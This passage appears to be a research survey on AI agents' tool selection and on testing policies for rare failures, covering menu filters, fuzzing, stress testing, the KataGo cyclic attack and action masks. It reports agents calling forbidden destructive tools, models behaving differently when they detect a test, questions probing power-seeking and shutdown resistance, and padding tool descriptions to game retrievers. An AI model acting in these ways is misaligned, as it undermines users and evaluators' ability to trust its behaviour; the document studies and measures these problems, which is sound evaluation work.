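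The gain from shuffling is uncertain, however. When the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds on the same task, model and number of candidates, shuffling averaged 54.4 per cent, below the single pass. Staged comparison cannot recover a correct answer that loses in an early round.

### Long menus and output limits

Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about long menus. They tested 21 configurations, each a model with a particular provider and settings, on synthetic office tasks involving accounts, emails, files and calendars. They kept each task the same but expanded the menu from 8 tools to 128. The added tools closely resembled the right ones but belonged to a different workspace, region or collection of records. They instructed the model to use only tools that matched the request on all three.

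In the main runs, the harness removed the incorrect tools from the menu after the model first called a correct one, which was possible only because the harness had the answer key. Increasing the menu from 8 to 128 tools lowered success by 12.3 percentage points in these runs, and by 17.5 points when the full menu stayed visible.

Most of the loss in the main runs was associated with a limit of 1,024 tokens on each reply. Many providers count reasoning towards this limit, and a reply that reached it ended the run. The limit left ample room for the call itself, since successful replies had a median length of 152 tokens. The share of runs cut off rose from 1.6 per cent with 8 tools to 13.6 per cent with 128, nearly always before the first call. In the nine configurations for which reasoning token counts were available, 70 per cent of the cut-off first replies to the long menu contained only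 reasoning, though most of these cases came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The researchers then raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six configurations that the harness cut off most often. These configurations' loss from the long menu shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. In an earlier test, raising the limit to only 4,096 tokens barely reduced the loss for the two heavily affected configurations, from 23.6 points to 21.3, and they still reached the limit in 20 to 25 per cent of runs with the long menu.

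In the main runs, the eight configurations that the harness never cut off stayed within 3 points of their short-menu scores. Output limits do not explain every loss, however, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points despite almost never reaching the limit. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with the long menu in the main runs but lost 16.7 points when the full menu was always in view. Sending the menu with every request also uses some of the token budget for the whole run, which may explain part of Luna's loss.

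That budget was 128,000 tokens, and it caused the sharpest failure in the study. On tasks that required following a chain of records, the success rate was 91.2 per cent with 2 calls, 85.0 per cent with 14 and zero with 30. Nearly all the 30-call runs exhausted the budget. When a simple program followed the chain for the model, success on the 30-call tasks rose to 96.6 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also tested 12 configurations on ToolSandbox, an existing benchmark. Showing all the tools, instead of only those chosen for each scenario, changed success by −2.9 points (confidence interval −7.0 to +0.5), so the longer menus had no clear effect on success. They did add about 17,000 tokens per run.

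### Distraction and failed retrieval

A short menu can reduce distraction, but it can also leave out tools the agent needs. Kamiński and colleagues measured both effects by giving MiniMax M3 the same 150 tasks with different menus. The curated menu contained the needed tools and a few distractors. The other menus contained either the tools an embedding retriever ranked highest or the whole catalogue of 1,168 tools.

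| Menu | Tasks with every needed tool on the menu | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Curated, about 8 tools | 100% | 44.0% |
| 4 retrieved tools | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| 8 retrieved tools | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| 16 retrieved tools | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| 32 retrieved tools | 75.3% | 36.7% |
| All 1,168 tools | 100% | 36.0% |

Replacing the curated menu with 8 retrieved tools kept the length about the same but often removed a needed tool, and success fell by 20 points. Showing the whole catalogue kept every needed tool, but success fell by 8 points because of distraction. Menus of 32 and 1,168 tools scored nearly the same for different reasons, since the shorter one often lacked a needed tool and the longer one had far more irrelevant tools. The estimate for distraction is uncertain because it comes from one model and single attempts, and each score has a margin of error of about 8 points either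 way.

A stronger model could not make up for missing tools. Across four models, only one of 1,905 attempts succeeded when the retriever had left out a tool the task required. The model with the highest success rate on curated menus also had the largest drop when given 8 retrieved tools instead, from 54.0 to 30.7 per cent, while the weakest model fell from 37.3 to 21.3 per cent.

### Why the studies disagree

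The results disagree partly because the studies tested different models. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, small models such as Phi-4-mini declined most steeply, while Qwen3-30B lost far less on the same questions. Many of the configurations in ToolBottleneckBench use newer and stronger models. Stronger models can still have the problem, since GPT-5.4 lost about half its accuracy on diagnosis when the number of candidates rose from 5 to 640. Output limits cannot explain that study's main results, because the models in its standard test answered immediately, in six to eight tokens.

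The tasks also required different kinds of comparison. In ToolBottleneckBench, a model could check each tool against the request and reject any that belonged to the wrong workspace, region or collection. A model can't rule out diagnoses this way, because several may partly fit a patient's record. It has to judge which fits best, so each added candidate increases the chance that a wrong one will look slightly better than the right one. Choosing a tool from a real catalogue may resemble either task, depending on how clearly the descriptions distinguish the tools.

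Similarity between options seems to matter more when the list is long. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain library size and then dropped sharply, and similarity between skills was a main cause of the drop. Kamiński and colleagues found that similar tools did little harm in menus that held only the needed tools and eight distractors. Even with distractors selected for their similarity, two strong models called the right tool on the wrong server in at most 0.6 per cent of runs. None of these experiments varied model strength, menu length and similarity together, so how the three interact is still uncertain.

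### Better retrieval and clearer descriptions

When the retriever leaves out a required tool, the fix has to come before the menu reaches the model. Xu and colleagues compared two retrievers that each selected 16 functions from a catalogue of 2,048. A word-matching retriever included all the required tools 19.4 per cent of the time. The other first picked a connector (the service a group of tools belongs to) and then ranked the tools within it, and it included them all 77.8 per cent of the time. Neither retriever used the model, so a better model could not have produced this gain.

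The agent can also search for tools itself. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning to search a large tool repository over several turns. A search earns credit only if it finds a needed tool that earlier searches missed. The final selection earns credit only if the searches found every needed tool, so the model is not rewarded for guessing the name of a tool it never found. For the first 30 per cent of the training data, each search covers a single category, so the model must learn to tell similar tools apart. Dai and colleagues report that the method outperformed strong baselines on tasks that needed repeated searches and combinations of tools.

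The wording of a tool's description can determine whether the tool reaches the menu. Repantis and colleagues found that in MetaTool, a set of tool-selection questions, the right tool for a question about "time dilation" could have a name like `reflect_notes`, which shares no words with the question. A standard word-matching method ranked the right tool first for 33 per cent of questions, and an embedding method did so for 60 per cent. Someone who wants a tool called more often could exploit word matching by filling the tool's description with likely search terms.

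Wording also affects the model's choice once the tool is on the menu, as the OpenAgent experiments with renamed tools showed. Poor descriptions are common. Kamiński and colleagues cite an analysis that found at least one defect in 97 per cent of the descriptions it examined on Model Context Protocol servers.

General advice in the prompt helps less. Xu and colleagues instructed models to check the connector, the operation and the arguments before every call. Success on long tasks rose by 1.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

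### Menus that adapt to the request

A fixed menu length wastes space on easy requests and may be too short for hard ones. Repantis and colleagues trained a small policy to choose the length for each request. It moves down the retriever's ranking one tool at a time, looks at the similarity scores so far, and decides whether to stop or continue. If the menu contains the right tool when it stops, its reward is

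−log₂(K/N),

where K is the number of tools on the menu and N the number in the catalogue. K/N is the probability that a random menu of that length would contain the right tool, so success with a short menu earns more. With 500 tools, finding the right one in a menu of 3 earns 7.4 and finding it in a menu of 100 earns 2.3. A menu without it earns nothing.

They tested the resulting menus on 120 requests, with 370 functions in the catalogue and Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing from the menu.

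| Menu | Right tool on the menu | Right tool chosen when on the menu | Right tool chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

The model chose more accurately from the adaptive menus, but these left out the right tool more often, so the fixed menu of five did slightly better overall. Choice accuracy also overstates the benefit of shorter menus, because it counts only requests where the right tool was on the menu, and for shorter menus these were more often easy requests. The 100 per cent in the last row was guaranteed, because the model had to choose a tool and saw only one.

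The difference is clearer on the 23 requests where the retriever ranked the right tool second to fifth. The model chose the right tool 76.8 per cent of the time when it appeared on the adaptive menu, and 60.9 per cent of the time from the menu of five. But the adaptive menu included the right tool for only 62.3 per cent of these requests, so overall the model chose correctly about 48 per cent of the time with the adaptive menu and 61 per cent with five tools. Showing a few extra tools was therefore better here for an agent that has to complete the task. The adaptive menu saves tokens, and a reward that penalised leaving out the right tool more heavily might better balance that saving against accuracy.

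### Showing only the next useful tool

A filter can also select tools based on the state of the task. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes each tool by the facts it requires and the facts it produces. A tool can run when all the facts it requires are known, and the facts it produces are then added to the known facts. The filter searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal, then shows the model only the first tool in that sequence.

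Suppose a user asks an agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 p.m. The agent knows the date, a description of the event and the new time, but `update_event` also requires the event's ID. `search_events` produces that ID, so it is the only tool on the first menu. After the search, the menu contains only `update_event`. A looser filter that showed every tool that could run might also include `create_event`, and calling it could leave the user with two appointments.

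Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolMenuBench*, compared such filters on seven models, with simulated office tools and catalogues of 25, 100 and 250 tools.

| Menu | Average tools shown | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 125 | 32.1% | 56,062 |
| Best 5 by shared words | 4.8 | 22.1% | 3,200 |
| Every tool able to run | 26 | 24.0% | 13,522 |
| Next useful tool only | 0.99 | 85.7% | 1,125 |

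The five-tool menu did worse than the full catalogue, so a short menu is not enough by itself. The next-step filter did far better, but it left about one tool on the menu, so the model had little left to choose. The filter also relied on a correct list of each tool's requirements and effects and a formal statement of the goal. The result is therefore better evidence that planning with reliable tool information works than that models can choose well. With the filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed only 62.2 per cent of the tasks, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all of them.

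The size of the gain also depends on the benchmark. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, the next-step filter succeeded only as often as the best alternative that used the same kind of information about the tools, although it used about 90 per cent fewer tokens than showing the agent every tool.

In ToolMenuBench, the next-step filter also cut menu appearances of risky tools, such as those that delete files or send messages, from about 207 per task to 0.7. This leaves fewer chances for a harmful choice, but hiding a tool is weaker than a hard limit on permitted calls, since a model may still name one that is not on its menu. How much harm the filter prevents also depends on how often agents misuse the tools they are shown. In DynamicMCPBench, models called a forbidden destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs that offered one (0.9 per cent).

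Real catalogues rarely include the information the filter needs. If the entry for `search_events` does not list an event ID as an output, the filter finds no route to the goal and shows an empty menu. The method also assumes known facts remain true, because it adds facts to s and never removes any. If someone else deletes the appointment after the search, the filter will still offer `update_event` with an ID that no longer works.

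## Testing a policy when most choices can never be tried

Developers who hide risky tools from an agent still need to know how often it will make a harmful choice. The simplest test is to draw situations at random from those the policy will meet, let it choose, and count the failures. If the policy fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes all N trials with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 5 per cent when

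p ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After N trials without a failure, 3/N is therefore a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and testers check 3,000 randomly chosen calls and find no harmful ones. The upper bound on the rate of harmful calls is then 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 a day. To lower the bound to one a day, testers would have to check three million calls and find no harmful ones. To lower it to one a year, they would have to check about 1.1 billion. A single harmful call among the three million would raise the bound from 1.0 to about 1.6 a day.

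The formula does not include the number of available actions, so testing a policy with a trillion options takes no more trials than testing one with ten. The trials sample only what the policy does. For the same reason, the bound holds only for situations drawn the same way as the tests. Wibowo and colleagues found that none of the robustness studies they mapped had tested a change in what the policy observes or in how its chosen actions are carried out. The trials must also be independent. Ten thousand calls from 50 conversations provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials if calls in the same conversation tend to fail together.

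Finding a policy's failures by random testing can take more episodes than training it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stay standing, using about 300,000 episodes each. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on as many random episodes as it was trained on would still have had a 6.5 per cent chance of finding no falls.

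### Covering every pair of settings

A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for every pair of settings, or for every triple if the tester wants more coverage. Suppose a dispatching simulator has ten yes-or-no settings, such as rain, a closed bridge or a broken radio. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. *FairSense* (2025) reports that 12 runs can cover every pair, but six are enough. In the first run, every setting is off. Each setting is on in a different set of three of the other five runs, which is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three runs from five. Any two of these sets share a run, so every pair of settings is on together at least once. No two sets are the same, so each setting in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off.

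For k settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every group of t settings grows in proportion to log k. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) gives the constant as roughly vᵗ. For pairs, *Partial Covering Arrays* (2016) quotes a sharper result, that the number approaches (v/2) log₂ k as k grows.

Adding settings therefore takes few extra tests, and the same construction covers every pair among 1,000 yes-or-no settings in 14. Adding values to each setting takes many more, because an array always needs at least vᵗ tests, which is 100 for pairs of ten-valued settings and 1,000 for triples. For a *Dota 2* action, whose two largest parts have 189 and 81 values, covering every pair takes at least 189 × 81 = 15,309 tests, compared with 1.8 million for every combination. The 16 robot tasks that Wang and colleagues used for training follow the same principle.

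*TestifAI* (2026) points out that the method assumes most failures depend on only a few settings at once. Even when that is true, a learned policy may mishandle a pair of settings only in some situations, so it can pass the one run that includes the pair.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured how much covering arrays miss, using models that answer questions about images. They combined five kinds of image damage with five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths, and tested 1,500 questions under all 400 combinations, so they knew what any shorter test would have missed. On the questions that a model answered correctly both without changes and with each of the 40 single changes, two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests, but they failed at least one combined test on between 26 and 29 per cent of the questions.

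| How the 25 combined tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array, average of 64 designs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The arrays treated the kind and strength of each change as four settings. They covered every pair of values from different settings but only 25 of the 400 full combinations, so a failure that needs one exact combination of all four would appear in an array only one time in 16. The learned order did best because different models tended to fail on the same combinations. But it needs full results from earlier models, and collecting those from scratch would have taken more than 300,000 calls. The experiment did not involve policies that act, where a mistake also changes the situations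 that follow.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to make a system fail in simulation. At each step the adversary picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. The system responds, and the simulator updates the situation and checks for a failure. Among the sequences of disturbances that end in failure, the adversary tries to find the one with the highest

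log P(x₁ | s₁) + log P(x₂ | s₂) + … + log P(x_T | s_T),

where P(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ in situation sₜ. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the search favours the likeliest route to a failure. A crash that needs two disturbances with probabilities of 1 in 100 each is ten times as likely as one that needs five with probabilities of 1 in 10.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of this kind on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, in encounters involving two or three aircraft. The researchers reported the results to the system's developers. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the failure as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The adversary controls the encounter by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators, so it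 doesn't need access to the system's internals. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the approach to maritime systems.

An adversary that always starts from the same situation can miss failures that depend on the starting conditions. *Dynasto* (2026) tests self-driving systems by replaying successful attacks from different starting positions. With the same testing budget, it found about 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than a learned adversary alone.

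Fuzzing is a software testing technique in which the tester starts with a pool of scenarios, makes small changes to some of them, runs the policy and uses the results to decide which scenarios to change next. One fuzzing program, MDPFuzz, chooses scenarios based on the policy's reward and estimates how new the resulting situations are, as *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) explains.

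*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on a car climbing a hill, a two-legged walking robot and a simulated city drive. MDPFuzz was consistently the best at finding crashes, while a fuzzer designed for variety found more kinds of crash. Random testing, which earlier studies had often left out of their comparisons, did better than many of the specialised methods, particularly on simple tasks. Guided search mattered more on more complex tasks. Retraining on the crashes made the policies more robust in most cases.

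A search may also find failures that no policy could avoid, such as a crash when the car starts too close to a wall. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy could complete the same scenario. This check excludes impossible scenarios, but it also excludes avoidable crashes if the second policy crashes too.

Stress testing and fuzzing do not give a failure rate by themselves, because they search for scenarios that cause failures. A search that finds no failures may have been too weak, or the simulator may lack the disturbance that would have caused one.

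### Learning where failures are likely

A learned failure predictor can direct tests towards risky situations and still give an estimate of the overall failure rate. Uesato and colleagues recorded which starting conditions led to failures while an agent was training. Agents fail often early in training, so this record contains many more failures than tests of the finished agent would. They then trained a network f(x) to predict the probability of failure from starting conditions x. To find a failure quickly, they drew a batch of starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

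Estimating a rate takes an extra step, because risky starts are now overrepresented. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of a start and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ Cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where Cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. Uesato and colleagues made q(x) proportional to p(x) multiplied by the square root of f(x), which gives the least noisy estimate if the predictor is accurate.

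Suppose 1 per cent of an ambulance dispatcher's shifts include a motorway pile-up, and the dispatcher leaves a patient without an ambulance in 1 per cent of those shifts and no others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 shifts, so a test of 1,000 random shifts would find no failures 90 per cent of the time. If a predictor is used to choose shifts so that half include a pile-up, a test of 1,000 shifts will include about 500 pile-ups and five failures. To correct for the extra pile-ups, each failure is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which makes the estimated failure rate 5 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

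In a driving simulator, the predictor found the median agent's first failure after about 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoids, it took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The median improvements were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoids. The gains in estimating failure rates were smaller. To come within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, the method needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

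The predictor can miss a kind of failure that earlier versions of the agent never showed. Suppose the dispatcher also fails in 1 in 10,000 ordinary shifts for some new reason. The test includes only about 500 ordinary shifts, so there is a 95 per cent chance that it includes no such failure and gives an estimate about half the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average, because a failure in an ordinary shift would have a weight of nearly 2. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of tests.

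Later methods also learn from systems that are easier to test. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines many runs of a simulator or a related policy with a few runs of the real target, and uses the target's results to correct the predictions. Across driving, robot-arm and quadruped tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

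### Forecasting from the worst of a sample

Even when a test finds no failures, some inputs may have come closer to causing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict what will happen with many more inputs. For each query in a sample, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

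log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast of the riskiest query among that many.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19. The forecast for the riskiest query in a million is therefore 10^(−1.19), or about 6.5 per cent, although no query in the sample had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour. Even if each of a million queries has only a 1 in a million chance, the probability of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

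Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75 per cent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

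The method relies on measuring the probability of a mistake, but a policy that always takes its highest-scored action either makes a particular mistake or doesn't. Jones and colleagues faced a similar problem with two-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. They used the model's probability for each answer and counted a mistake when the probability of the undesirable answer was above one half. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

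The ten highest scores can differ a lot from one sample to another, and the line may not continue straight. A failure that depends on a phrase absent from the sample could be far more likely than the line predicts. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false if people adapt their requests to find weaknesses.

### How weak players beat KataGo

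Training an opponent against a policy is a strong test of this last problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, this way. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Players had used it since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, none had discovered the weaknesses this test found.

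An initially untrained network learned by playing against fixed copies of the Go program KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against this version and got a different opponent, which used what they call a cyclic attack.

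In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the opponent lures KataGo into building a large group that forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole group.

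The opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With 10 million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the opponent's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

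KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original opponent then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a longer version of this defence and two others. In the second defence, KataGo and an opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was the cause of the weakness.

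| Defence | How the new opponent won | Defender's search steps per move | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Lured KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
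| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already met, and after the nine rounds KataGo could usually beat every earlier opponent. But it had learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general, so a new opponent only had to find a shape it still misjudged. Humans find these variations about equally easy to deal with. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, which limited how many attacks KataGo could practise against.

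The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness can occur without KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does, but they did not test this. The defences did make attacks require more computation. The opponent that won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which a hybrid of the two network types resisted cyclic positions better than KataGo's type but remained vulnerable. Other researchers have looked for ways to find such weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations that a policy handles badly, without training an opponent.

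### Canary tools

A test can also help explain why a policy chose badly. Most menu benchmarks record only that an agent called the wrong tool. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, add altered copies of real tools to the menu, each with one specific flaw. If the agent calls one of these copies, the copy's flaw suggests what the agent overlooked. For example, GPT-4.1 had to convert 5 miles to kilometres and called `advanced_convert_units`, advertised as having research-grade accuracy, instead of the ordinary `convert_units`.

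They tested eight models on 120 tasks with 12 real tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which a model called each type of canary when it was available. The middle column is the average of six commercial models, and the last column is for a small open model.

| Canary | Flaw in the copied tool | Six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Claims more power than the task needs | 21.6% | 19.7% |
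| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | Works for only one case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Returns old stored data, as its description says | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | Requires an access key that the agent lacks | 0.8% | 24.5% |

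Across all types, the average share of a model's calls that went to canaries ranged from 1.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8 per cent for Llama. GPT-4.1, at 31.1 per cent, did worse than the small Qwen3-8B. Agents that called a canary completed the task 52 per cent of the time if they then switched to a correct tool, and 16 per cent of the time if they did not.

An agent's mistake is easiest to diagnose when the tool's description reveals the flaw. An agent that calls a tool labelled out of date has either missed the label or ignored it. The two most successful canaries are harder to interpret. Choosing a tool described as more accurate may be reasonable if the menu mentions no drawback, and an agent cannot read about a login requirement that the description leaves out.

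The experiment also shows that results can change when a model detects signs of a test. In early runs, the tools returned obvious placeholder text. The stronger models detected this and stopped working on the tasks, so they called fewer canaries and completed fewer tasks. This made them appear more careful and less capable than they were. Anand and Chattaraj replaced the placeholders with realistic data so that all the models would continue.

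Random testing also gives a weaker bound when the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of them and always behaves well in those. If it passes 3,000 tests, only 300 of them show how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises every test, the results give no bound on its behaviour elsewhere. The testers may not know how many tests it recognises.

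### Failure rates and proof that a failure exists

Random testing, weighted tests guided by a failure predictor, and forecasts from the worst results in a sample can all estimate how often a policy fails. Each estimate applies to a particular distribution of situations, and the forecasts also assume that the fitted line continues beyond the sample. Covering arrays, stress testing, fuzzing and trained opponents show only that a failure exists. For example, KataGo's 97 per cent loss rate applies only to games against one specialised opponent. The canary rates likewise depend on menus deliberately filled with traps.

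A tester can combine the two approaches by searching for a failure, then counting how often the conditions that cause it occur in records of ordinary use. For KataGo, this would mean counting the games in which a large ring appears. But neither approach can show that an untested situation is safe, or that a measured rate will hold once people know about a weakness. After the cyclic attack became public, human players used it to beat several other leading Go programs.

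## Removing forbidden or impossible options

Designers know about some bad choices in advance. An ambulance with a flat tyre cannot answer a call, and no doctor should give a patient a drug the patient is allergic to. A designer can remove such options before the policy chooses, or replace a bad choice before it takes effect. Either method can prevent a choice that testers never saw the policy make, but only if the designer's rules describe that choice correctly.

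### How an action mask works

An action mask gives chosen options probability zero before the policy selects. A policy network usually outputs a score lᵢ, called a logit, for each action, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ).

The mask replaces the logit of each invalid action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the invalid action's probability is too, and the probabilities of the other actions add up to 1. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions whose logits are equal, so each starts with a probability of 25 per cent. If the third is invalid, the other three rise to 33 per cent each.

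The mask also changes what the policy learns. Policy-gradient training raises the log-probability of actions that led to high rewards, and the gradient determines how far each logit moves. Suppose the policy picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the mask, it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the logit of the invalid third action does not change.

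Huang and Ontañón prove that masking still gives a valid policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's weights, as the policy gradient theorem requires. This gradient is that of the masked policy, so training has to use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to compute updates.

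### Masks compared with penalties

A designer can also leave invalid actions available and penalize the policy for picking them. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, points out that an infinite penalty gives the same optimal policy as a mask. But a policy trained with penalties may never come close to that optimum.

Huang and Ontañón compared the two in μRTS, a simple strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. Each action has eight parts, and the first selects a unit by its square on the map. Usually only two squares hold a usable unit, so a randomly chosen square is valid 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4 × 4 map and 0.35 per cent of the time on a 24 × 24 map. The mask covered only the choice of unit and the choice of attack target, so the agents could still choose invalid values for the other six parts.

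| Map | Trained and tested with the mask | Best of four penalty settings | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The figures are average rewards per game. Agents with invalid actions masked found their first reward in the first 0.1 per cent of training on every map. Agents given the harshest penalty, −1 for each invalid action, earned no reward even on the smallest map, probably because the penalty discouraged them from exploring.

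Agents trained with a mask that excluded invalid actions still showed some useful behavior after the mask was removed, and on the three larger maps they beat every agent trained with penalties. But on the largest map they picked an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. The mask had always excluded those choices, so the policy had never learned to avoid them.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how training without a mask can lower the probability of an action in states where it is needed. Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. The same network weights determine the agent's behaviour at the staircase, so the probability falls there too, before the agent reaches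 it. If K is the total downward pressure that carries over, the probability of descending at the staircase is at most e⁻ᴷ/n, where n is the number of actions. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, it fell from about 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames.

The agents mostly recovered with further training. With the strongest network, the final scores were 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without. Masking made a larger difference to training speed. Masked agents needed 63 per cent of the training run to reach a score of 1, while unmasked agents needed 84 per cent. The benefit also varies by task. Kanervisto and colleagues found that masking was crucial in one *StarCraft II* mini-game, helpful in a second and made no difference in two others.

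Masking requires knowing which actions are valid at every step, including after training, so Zabounidis and colleagues also trained their network to predict validity. On Craftax, the agent scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with its own predictions as the mask, a drop of about 11 per cent. They report a drop of 2 per cent, but that is relative to the unmasked agent's score of 43.9.

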